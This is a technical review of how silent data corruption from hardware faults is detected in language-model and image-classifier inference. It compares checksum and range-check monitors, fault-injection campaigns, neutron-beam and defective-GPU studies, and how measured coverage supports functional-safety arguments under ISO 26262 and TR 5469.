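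In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared this check with V-ABFT, a checksum method that sets its tolerance from statistics of the matrices. They tested four language models with seven or eight billion parameters in BF16, using 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 reading-comprehension questions. They ran each prompt under eight conditions, injecting faults during prefill or decoding and corrupting 1, 2, 64 or 256 outputs of a layer. This gave 8,000 runs per model, dataset and method.

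Each run flipped the same bit position in all the chosen outputs, which lay within a 64 by 64 block, to imitate hardware faults that affect neighbouring values. A run counted as a silent data corruption (SDC) if any token differed from the fault-free answer.

The norm bound's detection rate averaged 99% of V-ABFT's, and the check itself took 87% less time. The checksum added about 6 to 13% to the running time, while the norm bound added less than 5%, and almost nothing in the larger models. Neither method raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs.

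The 99% is relative to V-ABFT, so it shows only that the two methods are about equally good. Both missed some SDCs, including some caused by flips in the low mantissa bits. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that V-ABFT's tolerances may be as loose as the norm bound in these layers. Neither method covered the matrix multiplications inside attention, because the software fuses them with other steps.

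An undetected error in the key-value cache adds to the problem because the model reads it again for every later token and correctly performs each later multiplication on the corrupted data. When the researchers turned the cache off, so that the model recomputed the keys and values at every step, the share of SDCs fell.

The norm bound did much worse on the router of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, where its detection rate was 55% of V-ABFT's. The router produces eight scores per token, and a small error can change which experts the model uses. V-ABFT's tolerance may tighten with so few outputs, while the norm bound does not.

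### Ignoring harmless errors

ReaLM, developed by Xie and colleagues, has a tolerance because many errors do not affect the model's answer, and repeating the multiplication after every error would waste energy. It has no rounding to allow for, because it multiplies 8-bit integers and keeps the results in 32-bit integers, so any mismatch is a real error.

ReaLM calculates the difference between the two checksums in each column and adds these differences up. It uses the total to set a threshold, counts the columns whose difference exceeds it, and repeats the multiplication only if that count is above a limit. The rule reflects the danger of medium-sized errors in the robust parts of a model. For the fragile multiplications before normalisation, it does not tolerate a few large errors.

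Xie and colleagues fitted the limits so that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 0.3, or accuracy could fall by at most 0.5%. They then lowered the simulated chip's supply voltage, which saves energy but causes timing errors. At 0.72 volts, errors in calculating the keys in OPT-1.3B raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. Protecting this calculation with ReaLM took 23% less energy than with earlier methods. The circuit needed about 1.4% more area and 1.8% more power.

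ReaLM saved only about 3% of energy on the attention output and the last multiplication of each block, because few errors there are harmless. The study also assumes that memory delivers correct data, and it does not cover permanent faults. An operator who wants to find a failing chip would have to record the mismatches that ReaLM ignores.

### A checksum for attention

Attention multiplies queries by keys, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies these weights by the value vectors to get a weighted average. Ordinary ABFT has to check the two multiplications separately because the softmax between them is not linear. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) introduces Flash-ABFT, which replaces these checks with a single one.

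Suppose the attention weights for two tokens are 0.25 and 0.75, and their value vectors are [2, 4] and [6, 8]. The output is [5, 7], which adds up to 12. The value vectors add up to 6 and 14, and 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 14 is also 12. The accelerator can therefore append each value vector's sum to it as a checksum and process that sum along with the other elements.

The campaign flipped random register bits in a simulated accelerator running the first attention layer of four language models. Across 10,000 single-fault injections, the check detected 96.94 to 98.87% of the faults, depending on the model. In another 0.62 to 2.66%, the fault hit the checking circuit and raised an alarm although the output was correct. The remaining 0.3 to 0.5% went undetected, mostly because the flip produced NaN or another invalid number. The check added 5.3% to the circuit's area and less than 1.9% to its energy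 use.

Titopoulos and colleagues counted a fault as detected if the two checksums differed by more than 10⁻⁶. They did not check whether the fault changed the model's answer, so their result does not measure recall over SDCs.

The algebra also suggests that the check would miss an error in the attention weights, because both sides of the comparison use the same weights. If a fault changes the weights in the example to 0.5 and 0.5, the output becomes [4, 6], which adds up to 10, and the checksum becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 14, which is also 10. The campaign included flips in the registers that hold the queries, from which the accelerator calculates the weights, and it is hard to see how the check could have caught them.

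### Checksums for selected layers

Huang, Di and Li also tested checksums on only the most fragile multiplications in language models, such as the attention output projection and the down-projection. These multiplications account for 31 to 32% of the matrix work. They estimated the saving from this share and did not measure running time.

Coverage here means the share of the accuracy loss avoided, and it ranged from 80.04% for Gemma on HumanEval to 90.31% for Phi on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. This is a different measure from the share of harmful faults that the checksum detected. For example, a fault that happens to correct a wrong answer reduces the accuracy loss, so the same number of detections can produce a different coverage figure.

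### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The studies divide by different totals:

| Method | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated first token | 82.2% | Trials in which a fault reduced accuracy |
| Row checksum in BF16 | 76% | Single exponent flips in the output, harmful or not |
| Norm bound | 99% | V-ABFT's detection in the same layers |
| Attention checksum | 96.9–98.9% | All injected faults, including those in the checker |
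| Selective checksums | 80.0–90.3% | Accuracy lost because of faults |

The attention checksum's 98.9% therefore does not show that it is better than the BF16 checksum, at 76%. Suppose that only 40 of Khosla's 400 exponent flips would have changed a model's answer. Recall on those 40 would be 100% if all of them were among the 304 flips that raised an alarm, but 50% if 20 were among the 96 misses. The published figure would be 76% in both cases.

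The injected faults also differ. Khosla and Altenbernd and colleagues changed finished outputs, while Titopoulos and colleagues flipped registers during the computation, where one flip can affect many later steps. The tolerances differ too. A looser tolerance lowers both detection and false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same tolerance.

The comparison between the norm bound and V-ABFT is more informative because both methods were tested with the same kinds of faults, models and prompts. To compare other monitors, a team can save one list of faults, test every monitor on it, and set each monitor's tolerance to give the same false alarm rate.

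## Whether injected faults behave like real ones

The recall measured in a campaign applies to a chip in service only if the injected corruptions resemble real ones in form and in how often each form occurs. The form of a corruption is how many values change, where they are and how large the errors are. A campaign that includes every real form can still give a misleading recall if it injects the rare forms as often as the common ones.

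### Error shapes in a neutron beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues made the most direct comparison between injected and real faults. They put GPUs in a neutron beam and ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet on a Kepler, and YOLOv3 on a newer Volta. They also ran matrix multiplication by itself, because it makes up 70 to 86% of the networks' operations and its wrong values can be observed before later layers hide them.

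They sorted the faulty output matrices by the pattern of wrong elements:

- single: one wrong element;
- line: several wrong elements in the same row or column;
- square: four or more wrong elements within a rectangle;
- random: wrong elements with no clear pattern.

In most cases, one neutron corrupted more than one element of the output. A GPU divides a large matrix into tiles and gives each tile to one processor block. If a fault makes the scheduler assign a thread to the wrong block, or if some threads fail to synchronise, much of the tile comes out wrong, producing a square error. Flips in registers and caches usually cause single or line errors.

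The pattern also depends on the chip. Rech (2022), in *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars?*, a talk by a member of the same team, gives these shares for convolutions:

| Chip | Single | Line | Square | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 43% | 12% | 45% | – |
| Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) | 64% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

The sizes of the errors differed too. On the GPU they varied widely, while on the TPU, which computes in INT8, 91% of the wrong values were off by exactly one. A fault model that suits the GPU would therefore greatly exaggerate the size of most errors on the TPU.

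### Why ECC prevented so few errors

On the Kepler GPU, the team compared runs with and without ECC. The critical shares for ResNet are from Rech's talk.

| Network | Fall in SDC rate with ECC | Critical share of SDCs without ECC | Critical share with ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 21% | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 5% | 25% |
| ResNet | 22% | 8% | 16% |

In a plain matrix multiplication, ECC cut the SDC rate to about a tenth. It helped the networks much less because their later layers already mask many memory errors. ECC corrects mostly single and line errors, which are less dangerous to a network than square ones. It leaves the square errors from the scheduler, so a larger share of the remaining SDCs is critical.

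This explains the direction of the change in YOLOv1 but not its size. If 8 of every 100 SDCs were critical without ECC, and ECC removed 21 tolerable ones, 8 of the remaining 79 would be critical, or 10%. The measured 61% corresponds to 48 critical SDCs, so the rate of critical SDCs would have risen about sixfold. It is not obvious how ECC could cause such a rise, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues don't explain it. Chance may account for part of it if the beam produced few critical SDCs.

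Crashes and hangs were more common than SDCs in every configuration. ECC increased crashes and hangs by up to 30% because it turns double-bit flips into crashes.

### Four fault models compared with the beam

The team then injected faults into YOLOv3 at the instruction level, using four fault models and 2,000 faults for each combination of fault model and number format. The table shows the critical shares. Those for single flips and the mix are calculated from ratios in the paper.

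| Source of faults | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random value in one thread | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random value in all 32 threads of a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four models combined | about 24% | about 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The fourth model sets a result to zero in every thread of a warp. These faults were much milder than the random values, and in FP32 only 4.0% of the zeroing faults affected the network's output.

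The mix gave a critical share close to the beam's, while single bit flips gave a share 3.53 times lower than the mix in FP16 and 8.66 times lower in FP32. Single flips also did not reproduce the error shapes. In a matrix multiplication, they always corrupted exactly one element, whereas 69 to 99% of the warp-wide faults produced square errors.

Two problems weaken the close match as evidence. The mix contained equal numbers of faults from each of the four fault models, but nothing suggests that neutrons cause the four kinds equally often. With other proportions, the result could have been anywhere from a few percent to about 50%. The two sets of figures also may not measure quite the same thing, because the beam percentages are shares of SDCs, while the paper presents the injection results as probabilities that a fault affects the output.

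The choice of video frames may also have raised all the injection figures. To save time, the team injected faults only while the network processed frames that had already produced critical SDCs in the beam. These frames may be unusually prone to such errors, for example because a pedestrian is only just visible. The comparison between single flips and the mix is less affected because both used the same frames.

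The GPUs are also old, the injector could not reach the memory buffers, and the experiment didn't test any monitors. It shows that single bit flips were a poor model of neutron faults on these chips, but it doesn't establish the right mix of faults to inject on a current GPU.

### The level of injection can change the ranking

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested whether the abstraction level at which faults are injected affects which protection looks best. They used three small image classifiers (LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18), each in an unprotected version and in three versions that each used a different method to limit activations (Ranger, Adaptive Clipper or Swap ReLU6).

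They corrupted weights and activations at the tensor level with a modified PyTorchFI, and imitated permanent faults at the instruction level with a version of NVBitFI. At the instruction level, they covered one thread on one processor block completely, with 10,496 stuck-at faults in its registers and 1,536 in the inputs and outputs of its arithmetic units. The instruction-level campaign took about 96 hours, compared with 3 hours for the tensor-level campaigns on a larger computer.

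At most 10% of the tensor-level faults caused a critical SDC, compared with up to 31% at the instruction level. Tensor-level faults never caused a crash or hang, while up to 47.5% of register faults did, mostly because a corrupted register led to an illegal memory access.

To compare the protections fairly, the team measured how often each stuck bit changed a value and then injected tensor-level errors at similar rates. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy at bit error rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Without faults, the unprotected network had an accuracy of 88.14%.

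| Version of ResNet-18 | Errors in weights, tensor level | Errors in arithmetic units, instruction level |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 30.66% | 67.27% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 41.26% | 50.35% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 30.64% | 71.70% |
| Ranger | 43.92% | 42.53% |

Of the four versions, Ranger performed best with weight errors and worst with faulty arithmetic units, where it did almost 25 percentage points worse than no protection. A team that tested only at the tensor level would have chosen the wrong method for arithmetic-unit faults.

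The study doesn't establish why the ranking changed. One possible reason is that a protection method also runs on the GPU, so a stuck bit in an arithmetic unit can corrupt the comparison between an activation and its bound. A tensor-level injector leaves the protection's calculations intact. The stuck bit and the injector also corrupt different values, even when the overall error rate is the same.

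The results are less clear on which protection prevents the most critical SDCs. For MobileNetV2, Adaptive Clipper is best at the instruction level and Swap ReLU6 at the tensor level in the results section, but the two are reversed in the conclusion. In both versions, the best method depends on the level. Esposito and colleagues argue that the instruction-level results are closer to reality because the faults are injected closer to the hardware. This is plausible, but they did not compare either level with faults from a beam or a defective chip.

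### Faults in a reconfigurable accelerator

Buccellato and colleagues compared their configuration-bit faults in AMD's FPGA accelerator with weight and activation faults injected in TensorFlow, using the same 14 image classifiers. In each campaign, they injected 5,000 faults per network and tested each fault on the same 500 images.

| Effect over 500 images | Configuration bit | Weight | Activation |
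|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence scores changed | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of images changed class | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% changed class | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that application-level campaigns underestimate the impact of faults, but this is true only of faults that had any effect. Among those, 47% of configuration faults changed the class of more than a tenth of the images, compared with 25% of weight faults and 8% of activation faults. Weight faults were the most harmful when all injected faults were counted, because many configuration bits don't control any active part of the circuit.

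The number formats also differ, with INT8 on the accelerator and FP32 in the TensorFlow campaigns. The activation faults were bits stuck at 1, while the other two kinds were bit flips. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the injection level from the effects of the number format and fault type.

Configuration faults rarely caused small changes, which is a more useful result for monitors. Only 2% of those with any effect changed just the confidence scores, compared with half of the weight faults. Outcomes were also distributed similarly across all 14 networks, whereas results in the TensorFlow campaigns varied greatly between networks. Ranking networks by their resilience to weight faults may therefore measure differences that matter little on this accelerator.

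### Chips that fail in service

Beams reproduce radiation faults, but many errors in data centres come from defective chips. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that, for every type of compute chip in Google's data centres, at least ten times as many defective chips pass manufacturing tests as the industry's targets allow.

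Most of the detailed evidence on accelerators comes from training language models, where thousands of chips work on one task for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or about 290 incidents per billion GPU-hours. The monitoring system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* detected 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 510 per billion.

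Both figures count only the incidents that someone noticed, so the true rates are probably higher. The 18 incidents came from only 13 faulty GPUs. Random soft errors would almost never hit the same GPU twice in such a large fleet, which suggests that persistent defects caused at least some of the incidents.

The ByteDance study *SDCs in the Wild* examined 23 defective GPUs in detail. Tests before deployment revealed 25% of the defects, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. The GPU vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes electrical resistance in the arithmetic circuits. The errors did not come from the memory, which had ECC. Units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the tensor cores.

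One defective GPU miscalculated the remainder of a division. The program used the result to look up an entry in a table and crashed because no such entry existed. In another case, at least six of ten training runs from the same starting point showed sudden jumps in the training loss, at different steps each time, while others ran normally.

When engineers repeated the computation that had first raised suspicion, some defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

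Operators therefore also look for errors during normal work. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a new defect can go unnoticed for weeks. For AMD GPUs used in training, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a check that repeats training steps, compares checksums and finds the GPU whose result differs from all the others in the same machine. The check caught more than twice as many SDCs as the vendor's own test.

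### How faulty machines differ from random flips

Ma and colleagues trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Each faulty machine ran in step with a healthy one. After each part of the computation, the software compared their results and copied the correct values to the faulty machine so that errors didn't carry over into the next part. The study concerns training, but its results are relevant to inference because the forward pass of training performs much the same calculations.

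The frequency and size of errors varied widely among the 15 machines. In the forward pass of the attention layers, one machine got 2.9% of the values wrong on average, and another got about one in 15 billion wrong. Six machines made no errors in the forward pass during this experiment. In the attention forward pass, the average relative error of the wrong values peaked at about 1 on one machine and more than 1,000 on another.

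The errors came in bursts. Two machines made many errors in the first few steps, probably because starting the training run put a heavier load on the system. In a longer run, one machine worked correctly for about 450 steps before it began making errors.

A campaign that flips one random bit per run differs from this in several ways:

- It treats each fault as independent, whereas a defective chip can make the same kind of error thousands of times.
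- It corrupts a value whatever that value is, whereas a defect may cause errors only for certain data.
- It leaves temperature, voltage and workload out of the model, although they can determine when a defect causes errors.
- It usually corrupts one value, whereas a defective unit can corrupt many results in the same burst.

An average detection rate means different things for independent random faults and for faults from a few defective chips. If a monitor catches 90% of independent random faults, it will probably catch about 900 of the next 1,000. If the faults come from ten defective chips, the same average can mean that the monitor catches every error on nine chips and none on the tenth. An operator with the tenth chip gets no protection, and testing that chip on more inputs won't help.

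The monitor can also change how often a fault occurs. One of the 15 machines rarely made errors when the software paused to compare results after each part of the computation, but its results differed at every training step when the software compared them only once per step. Ma and colleagues suspect that the pauses reduced the load on the chips. An injector causes the same fault whether or not the monitor slows the computation.

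### A checksum tested on faulty hardware

Ma and colleagues also tested checksums as a monitor on the faulty machines. They added them to all of a model's linear layers, in both the forward and backward passes, and ran the model in FP32 because the usual formula for the tolerance doesn't hold in BF16. The checks raised frequent alarms on only one machine and found few or no errors on the others.

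The machine with frequent alarms was one of those that had made very few errors in the earlier BF16 experiment. The two machines with the most errors there raised few or no alarms. Ma and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The errors may have been too small or too rare to exceed the tolerance.
- The extra work may have lowered the load on the chips and made errors less frequent.
- The errors may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications, where the checksums could not detect them.

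The third explanation fits the finding at ByteDance that tensor cores failed less often than other units. Another possible explanation is that FP32 and BF16 use different circuits, so a defect that appears in one format may not appear in the other.

The experiment doesn't measure recall, because the team did not record how many errors occurred while the checksums were running, and some machines may have made none. Even so, the result is very different from those of the injection campaigns in which checksums detected 76 to 99% of faults. Those campaigns placed every fault inside a computation that the checksum covered, or in the checking circuit itself. On a defective chip, some errors may occur elsewhere.

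### In defence of simple fault models

Simple injection has practical advantages over a beam or a defective chip. A team can repeat the same fault exactly, with and without a monitor, and trace its effect through every layer. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, could keep their faulty machines only until the provider repaired them. A team can also start injecting faults before the chip exists, when changing the design is still cheap.

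Speed also affects the choice of injector. On the FPGA, each configuration fault took about 10.5 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for a fault in TensorFlow. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* uses an instruction-level injector because circuit simulation would be far too slow for training a language model, but acknowledges that the injector does not fully reproduce intermittent hardware faults.

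The simple model is also accurate for memory faults, which caused most of the estimated failures for AlexNet on Eyeriss. Buccellato and colleagues likewise suggest that application-level injection may be a valid approximation for faults that corrupt only data.

Simple fault models can rank designs incorrectly. In the ResNet-18 results, the best protection against weight errors was the worst against faulty arithmetic units. This weakens the most common defense of simple models, which is that they should still show which of two monitors is better even if the absolute recall is wrong. A ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same under several fault models, including one that corrupts many values at once.

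### Fault models derived from circuits

The random-value and warp-wide fault models that gave results close to the beam tests came from circuit simulations of an old GPU design. Tung and colleagues also simulated a current data-centre GPU, at the level of individual logic gates. They simulated permanent stuck-at faults while the GPU ran 63 short test programs. The simulations took more than three million simulator hours.

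The simulations produced about 25,000 SDCs and 28,000 crashes or hangs. The SDCs contained about 600 million wrong values in total:

| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |
| Any other wrong value | 48.31% |

Among the other wrong values, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit. The low bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents. Most floating-point fault-injection campaigns flip every bit position equally often, and some flip only sign and exponent bits, so they cause enormous errors far more often than this circuit did.

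The type of error depended on the location of the fault. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of a processor block's output, mostly with zeros. Faults in arithmetic units usually affected fewer values and were more likely to produce a wrong but plausible number. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address.

Tung and colleagues turned these statistics into a template for software injectors. The user chooses a hardware unit and a number format. The injector divides a layer's output into groups of 32 values, picks which values to corrupt according to the measured spacing, and randomly turns each into a zero, an infinity, a NaN or a number with several flipped bits. The probabilities come from the circuit simulation, so the injector runs at software speed.

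The share of zeros may differ in a running network. The test programs began with their output memory set to zero, and many faults prevented the GPU from writing a result, so the zero remained. In a real network, the same memory may still hold activations from an earlier layer or image, so the fault would leave old values that could look normal.

#### Calibration with measured errors

A circuit simulation shows what each fault does, but not how often it happens in service. A team can adjust the proportions of its fault models until the results match those from a beam or from defective chips. With YOLOv3 in FP16, for example, the beam's critical share was 21%. A mix in which 64% of the SDCs came from single flips and 36% from warp-wide random values would give this share, because

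0.64 × 7% + 0.36 × 46% = 21%

Many other mixes would match the critical share equally well but could give very different recall. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the critical SDCs caused by random values and 20% of those caused by zeros. If random values cause two thirds of the critical SDCs and zeros cause one third, recall is 73%. With the proportions reversed, it is 46%. Because the critical share could be the same in both cases, the team should also match the error shapes, the sizes of the errors and the ratio of crashes to SDCs.

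### Which monitors should lose most

In this section, only the checksum test on faulty machines was meant to measure how monitors perform on real faults. The rest of the comparison is inferred from the forms the errors take.

Recall on real faults could fall most for range checks on floating-point networks. Their recall of about 99% was measured in injection campaigns where exponent flips caused most of the harm. In the simulated GPU, exponent bits flipped least often, and half of the wrong values were zeros, which lie within the bounds of almost every layer. A norm bound has the same weakness.

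But the loss may be smaller than these figures suggest. Recall counts only harmful faults, and many zeros and small errors don't change the decision. One fault can also corrupt many values, and a range check detects the fault if any of them is out of bounds. A random 32-bit pattern, read as an FP32 number, has a magnitude above 1,000 almost half the time. If a fault writes random patterns into all 32 threads of a warp, at least one value will almost certainly be that large. A range check should therefore detect warp-wide random values very well but warp-wide zeros poorly.

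Rech reports that a check inside max-pooling layers detected more than 90% of critical SDCs. The check raises an alarm when a value is more than ten times the fault-free maximum. Rech doesn't say in the talk whether the detection rate was measured with a beam or by injection, so it can't settle whether injected faults behave like real ones.

Monitors that track the distribution of activations may do better than range checks when a control fault replaces much of a layer's output with zeros, but they would probably miss a defect that slightly changes a few values. The quantile monitor may also miss other fault patterns, because its decision tree was trained on the bit flips in its own campaign.

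Running a network twice on one chip could lose even more detection coverage on real faults than a range check, because a defect that depends on the data can corrupt both runs in the same way. The method should still work well for an intermittent fault that affects only one of the two runs. Comparing results from different chips, as ByteDance and Meta do with their GPUs, should lose the least coverage, because it doesn't depend on the error taking a particular form.

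The most direct test would be to run several monitors on defective chips that an operator has kept, while a healthy chip computes the correct answers. Ma and colleagues had nearly all of this set-up, but they studied training rather than inference and tested only one monitor. The test would need many chips, since 15 machines with 15 different defects give only 15 independent cases. Even if a monitor detected the errors on all 15, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it works on at least 82% of such machines.

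## What a measured coverage supports in a safety argument

Suppose a monitor caught 99% of the critical silent data corruptions (SDCs) in a campaign. The team would like to claim that its diagnostic coverage in service is also 99%. The claim depends on six premises:

1. The injected faults take the same forms as real ones.
2. The team has weighted its results by how often each kind of fault occurs.
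3. The test inputs match those the network will receive in use.
4. The fault that corrupts the network does not also disable the monitor.
5. An alarm leads to a safe state in time.
6. The team's definition of an SDC matches the hazard.

Strictly, diagnostic coverage counts only detection, so a late reaction does not lower it. But in a safety argument, the coverage supports the claim that fewer failures will cause harm, and whether a failure causes harm also depends on the reaction.

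The objection to the first premise is that single bit flips often don't resemble the errors in irradiated or defective chips. Similar recall under several fault models, including some derived from beam tests or circuit simulations, would support the premise. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes a fault model as a simplifying abstraction. An analysis that applies a fault model to every element is complete only at the model's level of abstraction.

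The objection to the second premise is that a monitor may detect faults best in the parts of the chip that rarely fail. To answer it, the team needs the failure rate and the monitor's measured recall for each part and each type of fault.

### Inputs that match use

A campaign can inject realistic faults and still use unrepresentative images. For their 2021 tests on general photographs, Geissler and colleagues used 1,000 images from 20 randomly chosen classes. Their traffic-camera test used 100 images from each of 11 classes, and the network classified every image correctly when no fault was injected. These images suit a study of fault effects, but a camera on the road records some classes far more often than others, and many scenes that the network classifies correctly by only a small margin. In such scenes a small error can change the answer, and a range check is more likely to miss a small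 error than a large one.

Suppose a monitor catches 99.5% of critical SDCs in daylight and 90% at night. If 95% of the SDCs in the campaign come from daylight images, the measured recall is 99.0%. If a fleet does 30% of its driving at night and SDCs are equally common by day and night, recall in use is 96.7%. The monitor then misses more than three times the share of SDCs that it missed in the campaign.

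The supporting evidence would be recordings from the roads, weather and times of day in which the system will operate, with recall calculated separately for each condition. TR 5469 points out that test statistics rely on the test data being sufficiently similar to the data in use. It also suggests including rare but serious events more often than they really occur. A team that does this has to reweight the results to match the real frequencies before calculating coverage.

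### Faults that also disable the monitor

The vocabulary part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause. One of its examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors go wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not react.

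A range check that runs on the same GPU as the network can fail along with it. A voltage dip can corrupt both an activation and the comparison with its bound, and a scheduler fault can stop the check from running. Tensor-level campaigns include neither case. If 2% of the faults that cause a critical SDC also disable the check, a measured recall of 99% falls to 0.98 × 0.99, or 97%.

The monitor can also fail before the network does. For example, one flipped exponent bit can change a stored FP32 bound from 10 to about 1.8 × 10²⁰. The network still gives correct answers, so nobody notices, but the check now misses almost every error in that layer. A campaign that injects one fault per run cannot reveal this problem, because the problem requires a fault in the monitor and a later one in the network.

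A team can support the premise by injecting faults into the monitor's instructions, registers and stored bounds, and into the parts of the chip that it shares with the network. Running the monitor on a separate processor with its own clock and power supply makes it less likely that a single cause will make both the monitor and the network fail. The system can also test the monitor regularly by giving it an out-of-range value and checking that it raises an alarm.

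TR 5469 suggests using diverse hardware for redundant AI components, and using simulations to show that the redundant networks have no common cause failures. A simulation can show this only for the causes its designers thought to include.

### A safe state in time

After an alarm, the system has to act before the wrong output causes harm. In a car whose camera runs at 10 frames per second, the check may raise its alarm 100 milliseconds after the camera took the picture. Repeating the inference takes another 100 milliseconds. If the alarm returns, handing over to a backup might take 300 more. At 108 km/h, the car travels 15 metres in those 500 milliseconds. Repeating the inference is enough to correct a transient activation fault, but a corrupted weight or a permanent defect requires the handover.

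Geissler and colleagues give two examples of what the backup could be: another classifier or an emergency stop. TR 5469 warns that inertia or instability can carry a moving system into a dangerous state even after a backup controller takes over. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm while the system can still reach a safe state. Cutting the power may be safe for a stationary machine, but it is dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Every emergency stop after a false alarm also carries a risk.

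If the monitor still detects 97% of dangerous failures but 5% of its alarms come too late, the system responds in time to about 92% of those failures (0.95 × 0.97). The share of dangerous failures without a timely response has then risen from 1% to 8%, although the recall measured in the campaign is unchanged.

The best evidence comes from injecting faults into the complete system and measuring how long it takes to reach a safe state, especially in demanding manoeuvres. TR 5469 gives the example of repeating the final on-site test of a safety stop enough times to draw a statistical conclusion. By the same calculation as for recall, 299 timely stops in a row would support a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

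### A definition of SDC that matches the hazard

Most campaigns on classifiers count an SDC as critical only when the top class changes, which can leave out dangerous errors. For example, driving software might ignore any object whose confidence score is below 0.5. If a fault lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.55 to 0.45 but "pedestrian" remains the top class, the car ignores the pedestrian and the campaign records the SDC as tolerable.

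The same rule also counts harmless errors, such as misclassifying a bus as a taxi when the car would brake for either. If the monitor catches 990 of 1,000 SDCs counted this way, its recall is 99%. If only 260 of the 1,000 are dangerous, its recall on dangerous SDCs could range from 96.2%, if all ten misses are dangerous, to 100%, if none are.

A hazard analysis can identify which errors matter, and a driving simulator can show what the car does after each fault. The team can then calculate recall over the runs that ended in a collision or came close to one. In a simulator, engineers can inject faults at many levels and in combinations that road tests cannot reach, according to TR 5469, but they also need evidence that the simulation matches reality. Dangerous runs will be rarer than changes in the predicted class, so the campaign needs more injections.

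### Random and systematic failures

Even if all six premises hold, the coverage applies only to hardware failures. Functional safety distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs, for example, when a particle flips a bit or a part wears out. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail this way, but engineers can estimate a failure rate for a large number of chips and express it in FIT.

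IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate. TR 5469 repeats this definition. A software bug is a typical example, because it has the same effect whenever the same conditions arise.

Diagnostic coverage does not include mistakes that a network makes on healthy hardware, so a system with 99% coverage can have any rate of model errors. For example, a network may mistake an overturned lorry for a bridge. This failure is systematic because the same picture will produce the same mistake on any working chip, even after the weights are reloaded. The developers have to retrain the network, change its design or restrict where the car may drive. The frequency of such mistakes depends on how often cars meet such scenes,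 not on how often chips fail. TR 5469 refers to a separate standard, ISO 21448, for performance limitations of this kind.

Failures of defective chips are harder to classify as random or systematic. When a chip wears out early, the failure is random. But if a manufacturing flaw leaves the same weak circuit in thousands of chips, the failure is systematic, because fixing it requires changing the manufacturing process. A team that assigns such chips a constant random failure rate may overlook that many of them can fail in the same way.

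### What the standards say

ISO 26262 covers both kinds of failure. According to OneSpin, which makes chip-verification software, the standard requires circuitry that handles random faults, and engineers have to verify that this circuitry catches the vast majority of them. Injecting faults into the chip design can provide this evidence, for example with the sampling procedure in *Whose Fault Is It*.

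The standard has four safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers can divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent redundant elements, which lowers the level each element has to meet. However, ISO excludes the requirements for random hardware failures from this rule, so adding a second network to the car doesn't relax the hardware targets.

TR 5469 treats the hardware that runs AI like any other hardware that can fail at random, and refers to IEC 61508-2 and ISO 26262-11 for suitable fault models. It describes the vulnerability of deep neural networks to soft errors as low. It suggests estimating the fraction of failures that leave a network's behaviour safe by injecting faults, for example into individual weights, as a proxy for hardware faults. This proxy works much better for memory faults than for scheduler faults.

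The report also has a category for AI that performs diagnostics inside a safety system. A monitor with a trained decision tree would probably belong there, so the team would have to justify the monitor as well as the network. According to the report, existing functional-safety standards are insufficient for many learned models, and additional methods are needed.

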